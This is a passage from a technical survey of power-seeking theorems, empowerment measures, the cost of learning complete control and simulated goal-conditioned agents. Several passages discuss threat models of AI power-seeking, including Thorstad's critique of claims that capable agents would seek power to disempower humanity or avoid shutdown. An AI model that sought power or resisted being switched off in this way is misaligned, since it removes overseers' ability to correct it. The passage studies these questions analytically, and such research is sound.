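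The result that covers every discount rate applies only when one set of futures contains an exact copy of another, which happens in few worlds. The result for long-run average reward applies much more widely, but it covers only where the agent ends up, not whether each step along the way should keep options open. Suppose three rooms stand in a one-way row, and the agent can enter at the first or the second. With random rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor close to 1, POWER is 3/4 in the first room and 2/3 in the second. But in two cases out of three the best room is the second or the third, so an agent that enters at the first room takes an unnecessary step. Turner and colleagues use the same figures to prove that seeking POWER can be a detour for most tasks.

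POWER also assumes that the agent will act optimally, so it measures the agent's position, not its competence. Turner and colleagues propose a second measure that uses only the policies the agent knows. They describe a world with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among 10 to the power 10¹⁰. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that has learned the way to the other three states scores 3/4, and one that knows the way to all five scores 5/6. The agent always starts from the same place, so the whole gain comes from learning.

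### Where power gives no ranking

Turner and colleagues assume that an agent's rewards add up step by step. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) requires only that the agent maximise expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events. The paper treats the agent's utilities as unknown. It assumes that all outcomes are equally likely to be the good ones, that no assignment of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about.

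If one position offers all the lotteries that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will choose the larger set with probability 1. Free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objected that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that the results are also relevant to costs, since an agent may accept some risk to get the larger set.

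However, most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither set contains the other. Relabelling the outcomes makes more positions comparable, but Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all positions and still predict which of two an agent with unknown utilities is more likely to choose. The proof compares two powers over a lottery with *n* outcomes. The first lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. The second lets an agent make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. For ten outcomes, the two powers give the following expected utilities to an agent that wants to avoid only one outcome (utility 0 for that outcome and 1 for the rest) and to an agent that wants only one outcome (utility 1 for that outcome and 0 for the rest).

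| Power | Content with all but one | Wants only one | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.152 bits |
| Make one outcome three times as likely | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.133 bits |

Empowerment gives every position a number, so it ranks all of them and Tarsney's theorem applies to it. Here it ranks the power to rule out an outcome above the power to bring one about, which is the wrong order for an agent that wants only one thing. A different measure might reverse the order, but it would then be wrong for an agent that mainly needs to avoid a disaster.

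Tarsney finds one exception. An agent with *absolute power* can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive to such an agent. This supports complete control as a final goal in a world where every outcome is reachable, but it is less help to an agent choosing between two partial kinds of control along the way. Complete control over the reachable outcomes can also fall far short of absolute power, because there may be few of them.

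Some researchers have concluded from the power-seeking theorems that capable AI agents with a wide range of goals would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems do not establish this. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank for it, because they have other goals too. POWER is also only the ability to achieve whatever goals an agent has, so an agent could seek it to save the whales.

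Two of Thorstad's objections also bear on whether control prepares an agent for unknown tasks. One replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything outside it, and the symmetry argument implies that most reward functions favour going in. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that building a Dreamland would be an easy way to make agents harmless. Another response is that a sensible agent would regard all the ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this response but notes that it gives up counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid being switched off. This is the same objection as the one about the red and blue cars, and it applies to any measure that counts states without accounting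 for how much they differ in value.

The other objection is that the number of relabellings is a poor guide to how likely any of them is. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but Thorstad was never close to having it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of relabellings that favour crime without making crime more likely. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that designers try to specify good reward functions and that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice. The objection also applies when a designer does not know an agent's future task. A delivery robot may have to go to any door in a building, but nobody will reward it for standing with one wheel on a particular floor tile. If relabellings are not equally likely,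 a result that holds for most of them may not hold for most of the tasks the robot will face.

### Empowerment as a radius

The theorems of Ji and colleagues concern empowerment itself. From a given starting state, every policy produces a state occupancy. If we picture each occupancy as a point, the points that the agent can produce form a solid with flat faces and corners. Ji and colleagues measure how far an occupancy p lies from another occupancy q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

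D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s)/q(s)],

which is zero when the two are equal and large when p spends time in states where q spends very little. They prove that

potential empowerment = min over q of max over p of D(p‖q),

where p ranges over the occupancies the agent can produce and q over all distributions. Potential empowerment is therefore the radius of the smallest ball, in this measure of distance, that contains everything the agent can produce.

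If an agent can go straight to any of three places and stay there, the centre of the ball is the distribution that assigns a third of the time to each place. The distribution for always being in one place is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, from the centre. If each attempt succeeds only 80% of the time and ends in each of the other two places 10% of the time, the three distributions move towards the centre and the radius falls to 0.66 bits.

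The theorem explains why agents that maximise potential empowerment tend to go to central places, and it defines "central" by what the agent can do from there. In one of Ji and colleagues' simulations, parts of a five-by-five grid were open only to an agent with a key. The agent fetched the key, then went to the middle of the grid. When walls divided a larger grid in two and the agent looked far ahead, empowerment was highest at the opening between the two halves.

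They also express empowerment in terms of time. Suppose an agent repeatedly starts from the same state, runs a skill for a random length of time and sees where it stops. It can either pick a skill at random for each attempt or commit to one skill. Potential empowerment is the largest average reduction, on a logarithmic scale, that committing to one skill makes in the expected number of attempts needed to stop at a given state. In the noiseless example with three places, random picking takes three attempts on average and the right skill takes one, so the reduction is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits again. Ji and colleagues prove a similar result, which also holds in continuous worlds, for a variant of empowerment in which the agent picks a new skill each time the previous one stops.

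### A guaranteed gain and its limits

To connect empowerment to tasks, Ji and colleagues suppose that an agent first learns a set of skills, then finds out the reward function and picks the skill that earns the most. The reward of each state is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance equal to the number of states. An agent with only one skill expects to earn nothing, so any positive expectation comes from having a choice. If J is the expected reward of the best skill, then for any set of skills

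J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where I is the effective empowerment of that set, measured in natural units of 1.44 bits. Each bit thus guarantees at least 0.34 units of expected reward.

The first step of the proof uses the fact that the best skill earns at least as much as the better of any one skill and the average of all the skills. Both of these have an expected reward of zero, so the expected reward of the better one is half the expected size of the gap between them, which grows with the difference between their occupancies. The second step shows that skills can carry a lot of information about the future only if their occupancies differ greatly from the average. High information therefore raises the lower bound on the best skill's expected reward when rewards are random.

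This partly vindicates the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, because nobody needs to know the task in advance. But the guaranteed gain is often far below the actual gain. If the agent can go with certainty to either of two places, the guarantee is 0.34 and the actual gain is 0.80. With a hundred places, the guarantee is 2.28 and the actual gain is 25.1. Ji and colleagues report that the guarantee is most informative when an agent has strong control over a few clearly different outcomes.

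Because the bound can be so loose, more empowerment does not always mean a larger gain. Ji and colleagues compare two starting states. From the first, an agent can reach either of two places with certainty, so its empowerment is 1 bit. From the second, it can aim at any of three places, but it reaches the target with probability 23/30 and each of the others with probability 7/60, so its empowerment is 0.57 bits. The expected reward is 0.80 from the first state and 0.95 from the second, so an agent that maximises empowerment chooses the state with the lower expected reward.

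Their figures depend on setting the variance of the rewards equal to the number of places, which makes it 2 for the first state and 3 for the second. If every place has a variance of 1, the first state has a slightly higher expected reward, 0.56 compared with 0.55. But a small change restores the counterexample. If the agent at the second state hits its target 80% of the time, its expected reward rises to 0.59, while its empowerment is still only 0.66 bits.

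The guarantee does not hold in a continuous world. Ji and colleagues place any number K of target states inside a ball of radius ε and give the agent a skill for reaching each one. The mutual information is γ log K, which increases without limit as K grows. But if the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, no two skills can differ in expected reward by more than 2γε. With γ = 0.95, an arm that can put a crate down at any of a million points within half a millimetre of a mark has 18.9 bits of empowerment. Yet if the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the choice of point changes it by less than a thousandth of a unit. A cart that can reach only two rooms ten metres apart has 0.95 bits, and its choice can change the reward by 9.5 units.

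The guarantee holds in a world with discrete states because the prior there gives neighbouring states unrelated rewards. Under that prior, moving the crate slightly could matter as much as taking it to another building. This is false for most physical tasks, so a measure that counts distinguishable positions will overstate how well prepared the agent is for them.

The guarantee also fails when some states matter more than others. Ji and colleagues show that if rewards vary more in some directions than in others, the bound shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation in the direction of least variation. If rewards never vary in some direction, the bound is zero. They construct worlds in which the agent has γ log K of information, for arbitrarily large K, but gains nothing from it because the tasks differ only in ways that its skills cannot affect. For example, an agent might be able to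 learn either to set a lamp to any of a million colours or to lock and unlock a door. The lamp offers about 20 bits and the door offers 1, so an agent that maximises empowerment will learn to control the lamp, even if the people in the house care only about the door.

### Which policies the skills leave out

Skills that maximise mutual information can omit the best policy for a task, even under a prior that treats all states alike. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) prove in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that the learned skills do not, in general, include every policy that could be optimal. The state occupancies that policies can achieve form a solid, and a policy that is uniquely best for some task has its occupancy at a corner. The skills also lie at corners, but only at those farthest from the centre.

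For example, suppose an agent can aim at any of three places with an 80% chance of success. It can also follow a fourth policy, which ends in the first or second place 47.5% of the time each and in the third 5% of the time. The three aiming policies each lie 0.66 bits from the centre, while the fourth lies only 0.35 bits away, so the agent never learns it as a skill. Yet the fourth policy is the best one for any task that only requires staying out of the third place, since each of the others ends there at least 10% of the time.

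Eysenbach and his co-authors also prove that, under some assumptions, the average occupancy of the skills is the best starting point for learning a task that an adversary has chosen. This average is the centre of the ball, so it minimizes the greatest distance to any occupancy that the agent might need to produce. An agent that expected the worst possible task, like Gorno and Natenzon's pessimistic diner, would want to start there. It would still have to learn the task, and the theorem does not guarantee that any skill it already has will be enough.

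Fixing the number of skills and making them all equally likely, as many methods do, can cause a further loss. Ji and colleagues give an example with two skills, one of which always leads to the same place, while the other leads there half the time and to a second place otherwise. The agent conveys the most information, 0.322 bits, when it uses the unreliable skill 40% of the time, compared with 0.311 bits when it uses both equally. A continuous range of skill indices removes the problem, because the agent can assign a larger part of the range to one behaviour.

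### What it means to treat all states alike

The guarantee of a gain thus requires a prior under which no state matters more than any other and neighbouring states have unrelated rewards. This prior depends on how the designer divides the world into states, so it is not free of assumptions. Ji and colleagues noticed part of the problem. Splitting every state in two while keeping the variance of each reward the same shrinks the expected gain, although nothing in the world has changed. They therefore let the variance grow with the number of states, which exactly cancels the effect when every state splits in the same way.

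The effect of splitting states does not cancel when only some of them are split. Suppose the world consists of a garage and a garden, and the designer's description now separates the left half of the garage from the right half. The agent cannot choose between the halves and spends equal time in each. With two states, both rewards had a variance of 2. With three equally weighted states, the garden's reward has a variance of 3, while the average reward over the two halves of the garage has a variance of 1.5. The garden now matters more, although only the description of the garage has changed. The answer therefore depends on the description, as it does for Willems's cart, whose position one can record in metres and feet.

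The designer can prevent this by giving the two halves of the garage the same total weight that the garage had before. Ji and colleagues' theorem allows this, since it holds for any reference distribution that gives every state some weight. But the designer then has to choose the weights. This may be much easier than writing a reward for a particular task, because a rough idea of which parts of the world people will care about could be enough. Choosing the weights still requires a judgement about what matters, which an agent that only maximises empowerment cannot make.

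## The cost of learning every reachable trajectory

The theorems in favour of control assume that the agent already has the skills it needs, or that it will act optimally once it has a task, but a real agent has to learn its skills first. There are far too many trajectories to practise one by one, but an agent can often produce a trajectory it has never tried if it can predict what its actions will do. The effort needed to learn complete control therefore depends less on the number of trajectories than on how hard it is to predict the world and work out what is reachable in it.

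### Counting paths and states

On the open grid from the earlier examples, where the agent has five actions, 20 steps allow 5²⁰ paths, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, but these end in only 841 cells. In general, *n* steps allow 5ⁿ paths to 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. With 40 steps, the agent can reach 3,281 cells by about 9 × 10²⁷ paths. At a million paths per second, the agent would need three years to try all the 20-step paths and about 20,000 times the age of the universe to try all the 40-step ones.

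The number of states can also grow exponentially with the number of variables. A world with *k* yes-or-no variables has 2ᵏ states, because each new variable doubles the number. A house with ten lamps has 1,024 states, one with 50 has about 10¹⁵, and one with 300 has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

These counts exaggerate how much an agent has to learn. If it knows what its five moves do, it can follow any of the 20-step paths on request. If each lamp has its own switch, 50 simple skills are enough to produce all 10¹⁵ states. This works because a move has the same effect in every cell and no lamp affects another. Without such regularities, the agent would have to learn each path or state separately.

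### Deciding what is reachable

Suppose instead that the lamps stand in a row and have a single button. Each press turns on the first lamp that is off and turns off all the lamps before it. Starting with every lamp off, repeated presses go through all the combinations in binary order, ending with every lamp on. With 50 lamps and one press per second, reaching that last state takes about 36 million years. No agent will live long enough to do it, even though the state is reachable and the rule fits in one sentence.

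It is easy to see that the button eventually produces every combination, but under other rules, even finding out whether a state is reachable can be very hard. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies worlds made of yes-or-no variables, in which each operation has preconditions and changes certain variables. It proves that deciding whether any plan leads from a given start to a given goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description, however long it takes. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into a planning problem, so a planner that was fast on every planning problem would provide a fast way to solve them all, but no such planner is known.

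A program can search for a plan using little memory by repeatedly splitting the plan in half. To find out whether at most 2ᵏ steps lead from one state to another, it tries each possible halfway state in turn and checks each half the same way. It keeps track of only about *k* questions at once, though it may run for an astronomically long time. The problem is hard because the variables can act as a computer's memory and the operations as its program, so that the goal is reachable exactly when the program outputs "yes". According to Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if no operation has more than two preconditions. *Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation* notes that no algorithm can decide every case if the operations are general rules about objects and there can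 be infinitely many objects.

Continuous worlds can be just as hard. Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis, in *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (2000), report that reachability is undecidable for some simple nonlinear systems, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether one state can be reached from another. In one such system, a point moves in a plane divided into a few regions, each with its own linear rule. The digits of one coordinate can store everything to the left of a computer's current position in its memory, and the digits of the other can store everything to the right. The region containing the point then indicates the next symbol, and multiplying and adding constants moves the computer along its memory. The point reaches a certain target exactly when the program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine,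 for every program, whether it stops.

For a linear system, by contrast, Kalman's rank test settles the question with a few matrix multiplications. The undecidable cases also require unlimited precision. A machine that can distinguish only finitely many positions has finitely many states, so one could in principle check them all. These results concern the hardest cases, and many ordinary ones are easy. But an agent that is supposed to reach everything reachable has to handle the hard cases too, even though an agent with a single task may never meet one.

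### One recording of a linear system

Linear worlds are also exceptionally easy to learn. *A note on persistency of excitation* (2005), by Willems and three co-authors, proves what control theorists now call the fundamental lemma. For linear systems that are controllable in Willems's sense, the lemma implies that one sufficiently rich recording contains all the trajectories of a given length.

Suppose an agent pushes the cart once a second for 43 seconds and records each push and position. It then cuts the recording into its 24 overlapping 20-second windows. If the pushes were varied enough, the possible 20-second trajectories are exactly the weighted sums of these windows. The agent can therefore solve a set of linear equations to find the pushes for a course it has never followed, without writing down the laws of the cart's motion.

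Twenty-two independent windows are enough to produce every trajectory because each trajectory is determined by 22 numbers, which are the 20 pushes, the starting position and the starting velocity. For trajectories of length *L* in a system with *n* state variables, the pushes are "varied enough" if no single linear relation holds across every run of *L* + *n* successive pushes. A constant push fails because each push equals the one before. With one input, the shortest recording that can satisfy the condition has 2(*L* + *n*) − 1 steps, which is 43 for the cart.

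This form of the lemma assumes a noiseless system that obeys the same linear law everywhere. It fails if the track ends in a wall, because the sum of two recorded windows that both stop short of the wall may pass through it.

### Exploring before the task is known

In a random world with separate states, an agent has to estimate how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state, because it cannot add trajectories together. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) asked how much experience this takes. Their agent first explores without any reward, in episodes of *H* steps each. It is then given a reward function, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and must find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible, without exploring further.

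The algorithm creates a practice task for each state and time step that rewards the agent only for being in that state at that step. Learning these tasks gives the agent a collection of policies that visit every state it can reach with reasonable probability. The agent then follows policies from the collection at random, counts the outcomes of each action, and uses the counts as its model. Once given a reward, the agent plans with the model.

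With *S* states and *A* actions, the algorithm needs about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes for small ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. Jin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case. Learning a single task known in advance takes about SAH²/ε², so the minimum for being ready for any reward is about *S* times as many episodes.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the agent needs extra experience because it has to cover every state, since a later reward function might put all its weight on one it neglected. Coverage alone doesn't explain the whole factor, because an agent looking for a single reward in an unknown place also has to search everywhere. The rest comes from how much the agent has to know about each action. For one task, it needs only the average value of an action's results, which is a single number, but for all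 tasks it needs the probabilities of up to *S* different results.

Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that when the transition probabilities can differ from one step to the next, exploration for any reward takes at least about S²AH³/ε² episodes. An algorithm published in 2021 already matched this bound, so the number of episodes needed is now known up to logarithmic factors.

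Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that knows in advance the *M* tasks it may have to do. In each episode, their algorithm picks a task at random and tries the policy that would be best for it on optimistic assumptions. All tasks share one record of what the actions led to. The algorithm regularly compares an optimistic and a cautious estimate of how well it would do on each task, and picks a task more often when the two are far apart. It learns all the tasks in about SAH³ log M/ε² episodes, a number that grows only slowly as tasks are added.

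The table applies these formulas to a world as large as the grid, with 841 states, five actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1. The formulas omit constants and other logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between the rows are informative.

| What the agent prepares for | Formula | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One known task | SAH³/ε² | 3.4 billion |
| 841 known tasks, such as ending in each of the states | SAH³ ln M/ε² | 23 billion |
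| Any reward, revealed later | S²AH³/ε² | 2.8 trillion |

Learning to reach every state thus takes only about seven times as much experience as learning to reach one. Preparing for every possible reward takes 841 times as much, because the possible rewards are like an exponentially long list of tasks. Chen and Zhang's logarithm matches the experience needed to prepare for any reward once *M* is around eˢ. All the figures describe the worst case, in which an action can lead almost anywhere. On the grid, an action leads to at most five cells, so there is much less to learn.

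Earlier algorithms for a fixed set of tasks needed additional data at the start. In Ridel and Cohen's version this amount is S²AH⁴/ε, which exceeds the main data requirement unless ε is below 1/(SH), or 1/16,820 in this world. Chen and Zhang's algorithm does not need this additional data. For an agent that doesn't know its tasks in advance, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* compares exploring everything first with learning each task as it arrives. If we ignore the powers of *H*, exploring first needs less data when the agent will face more than about *S* tasks.

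None of this quite amounts to complete control. Jin and colleagues' algorithm ignores states that no policy reaches with a probability above ε/(2SH²), since they hardly affect the expected reward. In the example, the agent could reach such a state at most once in about 6.7 million episodes. The guarantee also covers only rewards that add up step by step, which leaves out instructions like "go back to the end you visited first". That instruction can be included if the state also records which end the agent visited first, which doubles the number of states. But to cover every instruction about the past, the state would have to contain the whole path so far, and there would be as many states as paths.

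### Learning only what is near

Every bound so far grows with the number of states in the world, which may be enormous or infinite. In *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, Lim and Auer (2012) proposed that the agent learn to reach only the states within a certain distance of its starting point, without wasting time on the rest. The agent can always return to the start with a reset action.

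The obvious version of this aim is to learn a policy for every state the agent can reach within *L* steps on average. Lim and Auer showed that the number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with *L*. *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2020) explains that the quickest route to a nearby state may lead through states the agent cannot reach reliably.

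For example, suppose that each of the first 20 steps takes the agent at random to one of two new places, so that it ends up in one of about a million places. Each of these has five levers, one of which opens the way to a treasure room. The room is always the same, but the right lever differs from place to place. An agent that knows all the right levers gets to the room in 21 steps every time. To learn them, it has to visit nearly all of the million places. With 40 random steps, there would be about a million times as many places.

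Lim and Auer therefore restricted the aim to *incrementally* controllable states. The agent can reach such a state within *L* steps on average while passing only through other such states and resetting whenever it strays from them. *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2023) shows that one can build this set in layers. The first layer is the starting state, and each new layer adds the states that the agent can reach within *L* steps by way of the previous layers, until there are no more to add.

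In the example with the levers, the agent needs on average 3 steps to reach a given place in the first round of branching, 9 in the second, 21 in the third and 45 in the fourth, because it has to reset whenever it lands on the wrong branch by chance. With *L* = 21, it learns to reach the 14 places in the first three rounds and stops. It never finds the treasure room, which it could have reached reliably. The restriction makes learning feasible, but the agent gives up some of the control it could have had.

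DisCo, the algorithm of Tarbouriech and colleagues, keeps a list of states it can reach. It returns to each of them, tries every action there and records any new states. If it estimates from its model that any of the new states are within reach, it adds the most promising one to the list. Otherwise it stops. The amount of experience it needs grows only logarithmically with the total number of states in the world. On a small chain of states designed to mislead exploration algorithms, it found all the states within reach sooner than Lim and Auer's algorithm.

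Cai, Ma and Du (2022) proved in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* that any algorithm needs at least about LSA/ε² steps, where *S* now counts only the states within reach and ε is the permitted relative error in travel time. Their algorithm comes close to this when the number of states grows only polynomially with distance. But the number of steps it needs depends on how many states lie within 2*L* steps, and Chen and colleagues show that there can be exponentially more of these than states within a distance just over *L*. The algorithm from Chen and colleagues depends only on the nearer states and also works in an infinite world. Gajane, Auer and Ortner (2023) showed in *Autonomous Exploration for Navigating in MDPs Using Blackbox RL Algorithms* how to turn almost any learning algorithm with good guarantees for one task into an explorer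 of this kind, though the explorer needs more steps.

### Why the agent needs a model

The algorithms of Jin and of Tarbouriech and their colleagues build an explicit model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a large class of worlds and goals, any agent that becomes just as versatile must also learn how its world works.

Their goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, such as "go to this cell, then push east and end up in that one", and either-or combinations of such sequences. The agent has to achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. If P is the true probability that some action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices then determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

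√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof derives the estimate from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose we want to know how often a push succeeds on a slippery floor. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press the left button and then have at most *k* out of 100 pushes succeed, or press the right button and then have more than *k* succeed. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely result. As we raise *k* from 0 to 100, the agent switches from right to left when *k* is close to the number of pushes that usually succeed. If it switches at 80, the probability of success is about 0.8.

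If a transition probability P is 0.8, an agent's behaviour reveals it to within about 0.06 when the agent achieves goals of up to 101 subgoals at 90% of the best possible rate, or goals of up to 1,001 subgoals at only 10% of that rate. An agent with complete control would achieve goals of any length at the best possible rate (δ = 0), so its behaviour would determine every transition probability exactly. Complete control therefore requires complete knowledge of how the world responds to the agent's actions.

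Agents with partial control can know less. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions need not have any model, and an imperfect agent can be ignorant of rare events. The theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average.

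The original proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and also showed that a smaller set of goals is enough. For agents that act at random, the proof requires δ < ½ and gives less precise estimates.

### Computing empowerment

Even with a perfect model, an agent has to work out what to do. For a single task in a world of moderate size, a computer can do this in less than a second. Standard planning works backwards from the last step and, for each state and action, averages over the possible next states. With S states, A actions and H steps, this takes about S²AH multiplications, or 70 million in a world with 841 states.

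Maximising empowerment is much harder, because the agent has to find the best way of varying its actions. The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which works on a table with a row for each sequence of actions, a column for each outcome, and the probability of that outcome in each entry. The algorithm starts by giving all rows equal weight and then repeats the following steps:

1. Average the rows, using their weights, to get the overall distribution of outcomes *q*.
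2. For each row *a*, calculate the divergence D(a) of its outcomes from *q*, in bits.
3. Multiply the weight of each row by 2 to the power D(a), and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The algorithm shifts weight from rows that duplicate others to rows with distinctive results. If p(a) is the weight of row *a*, then at every stage the true capacity lies between log₂ Σ p(a) 2^D(a) and the largest D(a), so the algorithm can stop when these bounds are close enough.

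In the earlier example, one skill always leads to the same place, and the other leads there half the time and elsewhere otherwise. If the algorithm starts with equal weights, the reliable skill has a divergence of 0.415 bits and the unreliable one 0.208 bits. The algorithm therefore lowers the unreliable skill's weight from 50% to 46%, then 44%, until it settles at 40%. The information rises from 0.311 bits to 0.317, then 0.320, and finally 0.322, which is the capacity.

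The number of rows makes the table difficult to learn. With five actions, each additional step multiplies the number of rows by five. For 20 steps and 841 possible outcomes, the table has 8 × 10¹⁶ entries, and a computer handling a billion entries per second would take two and a half years to go through it once. In a calm world, the agent can avoid the table by counting the cells within reach. In a windy one, it can combine two sequences only if they have the same distribution of outcomes. If the agent can react to what it sees, the rows are policies, and there are even more. The number of rules that assign one of five actions to each of 841 cells has 588 digits.

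An agent that seeks greater empowerment also has to repeat the calculation for every state it might move to. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore concludes that exact methods are practical only in small worlds, and uses learned skills to estimate a lower bound instead.

### Steps that cannot be undone

Most of these results assume that the agent can always start again. In reward-free exploration, each episode begins afresh. In autonomous exploration, the agent has a reset action, which Tarbouriech and colleagues introduce because it might otherwise get stuck. Richens and colleagues assume that every state is reachable from every other. These assumptions fail for a robot that has dropped a crate of glass, because it can't return to the state in which the glass was intact.

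Suppose an agent is in a room with ten unlabelled levers. It knows that nine ring different bells and one locks the door for good. At the start, it could ring any bell, leave the room or lock itself in. To do each of these on demand, it has to know which lever does what, and it can only find out by pulling them. If it pulls them in random order, it has a one in ten chance of leaving the door lever until last, when it can identify that lever by elimination, without pulling it. Otherwise it locks itself in before it has finished learning.

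In a large world, even a small risk at each step adds up. A world with 841 states and five actions has 4,205 state-action combinations to try. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being irreversible, the agent has about a 1.5% chance of trying them all once without taking an irreversible step. The learning algorithms need to try most combinations many times.

An agent that cannot reset may also be unable to tell whether a state it has never seen is unreachable or only hard to find. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that in worlds where the agent may be unable to return to some states, any algorithm whose losses eventually grow only logarithmically must first lose reward at a steady rate for a period that can be exponentially long.

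To learn about irreversible steps safely, an agent needs a source of information other than its own attempts, such as a simulator, the records of other agents, or a person who knows which lever locks the door. But even with this information, an agent might still pull the lever if its only goal were to be able to reach every reachable state. Since "reachable" means reachable from where the agent is now, locking the door makes the goal easier to achieve. A locked room with nine bells has far fewer states than the world outside, and an agent that has learned to ring each bell on demand has complete control over everything it can still reach. To prevent this, the designer has to fix the set of target states before the agent starts to act, or reward the agent for keeping states reachable as well as for learning to reach them.

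## Experiments with simulated agents that pursue control

Learning to control everything is easier in a simulator, where an agent can start again after any mistake and practise for billions of steps in a few days. Researchers have used simulators to train agents to reach any state or earn any reward, and to train others to seek out states that offer a lot of control. These agents learn a great deal without being given a task, but in almost every experiment the researchers had to decide which parts of the world the agents should learn to control.

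### Missed targets and arbitrary poses

A goal-conditioned agent that is rewarded only for reaching its target has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds, which may take a very long time. Hindsight experience replay (2017) solves this by changing the target afterwards. Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck to a mark and leaves it 20 centimetres to the left. The same pushes would have succeeded if the mark had been where the puck stopped, so the method stores the attempt again with that spot as the target. It can do the same with every state along the way. A recording of 100 steps contains 5,050 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and each pair is an example of how to get from one to the other.

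Relabelling teaches an agent only about states it has visited, so an agent meant to reach arbitrary states must first visit a wide range of them. In *C3PO*, Jacq, Orsini and colleagues (2022) wanted a policy that could reach "any arbitrary state the system can take", and they explored before they trained it. Their method runs 131,072 copies of a simulation at once. At each step it tries four random actions in every copy, then keeps 131,072 of the resulting states, favouring those in regions it estimates to be sparse. In a maze with two narrow corridors, this method reached the far room, while two standard exploration methods did not get past the first corridor.

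The states it found then became targets for a goal-conditioned agent. The agent's reward was the negative of the largest distance between any part of its body and that part's target position. An attempt succeeded if the body came within a set tolerance of the target, and the tolerance shrank as the agent improved. In a simulator that could run 30 billion steps in a couple of days, a humanoid learned to reach 90% of its targets within a tolerance of 0.25.

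Like the photograph of the cart, these targets specify where the parts of the body should be but not how fast they should be moving, so they fall short of arbitrary states. Each attempt also ended as soon as the body was close enough to the target, so the humanoid only had to pass through a pose, not hold it. For three simpler bodies, Jacq and colleagues reduced the strength of the actions to between 1% and 10% of normal, because one of the bodies otherwise tended to jump into the sky.

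Without restrictions, the exploration method mostly found poses in which the humanoid was on the floor. The researchers therefore gave no weight to states in which the torso was below a certain height, and they penalised the agent for going that low. Most of the poses a humanoid can reach are ways of lying down, so an agent that treated all poses alike would have spent most of its training on lying down.

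### Reaching any state from any other

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard set of tests for agents that learn from recordings without acting during training. The aim is to get from any state in the recordings to any other in as few steps as possible. The tests include walking a humanoid with 21 joints through a maze and using a robot arm to arrange cubes or press buttons. Often, no single recording contains the whole route to a target. In one set, each recording covers at most four cells of a maze, and the agent has to combine parts of up to eight recordings.

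*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) improved on earlier results by changing the order in which an agent learns distances. Many methods estimate a long distance by finding the intermediate state that gives the shortest route. This favours states whose distances the agent has underestimated. If ten routes are all 100 steps long and the estimates are typically off by 10, the smallest estimate will be about 85 on average. The agent then uses this figure to estimate longer distances, so the error grows.

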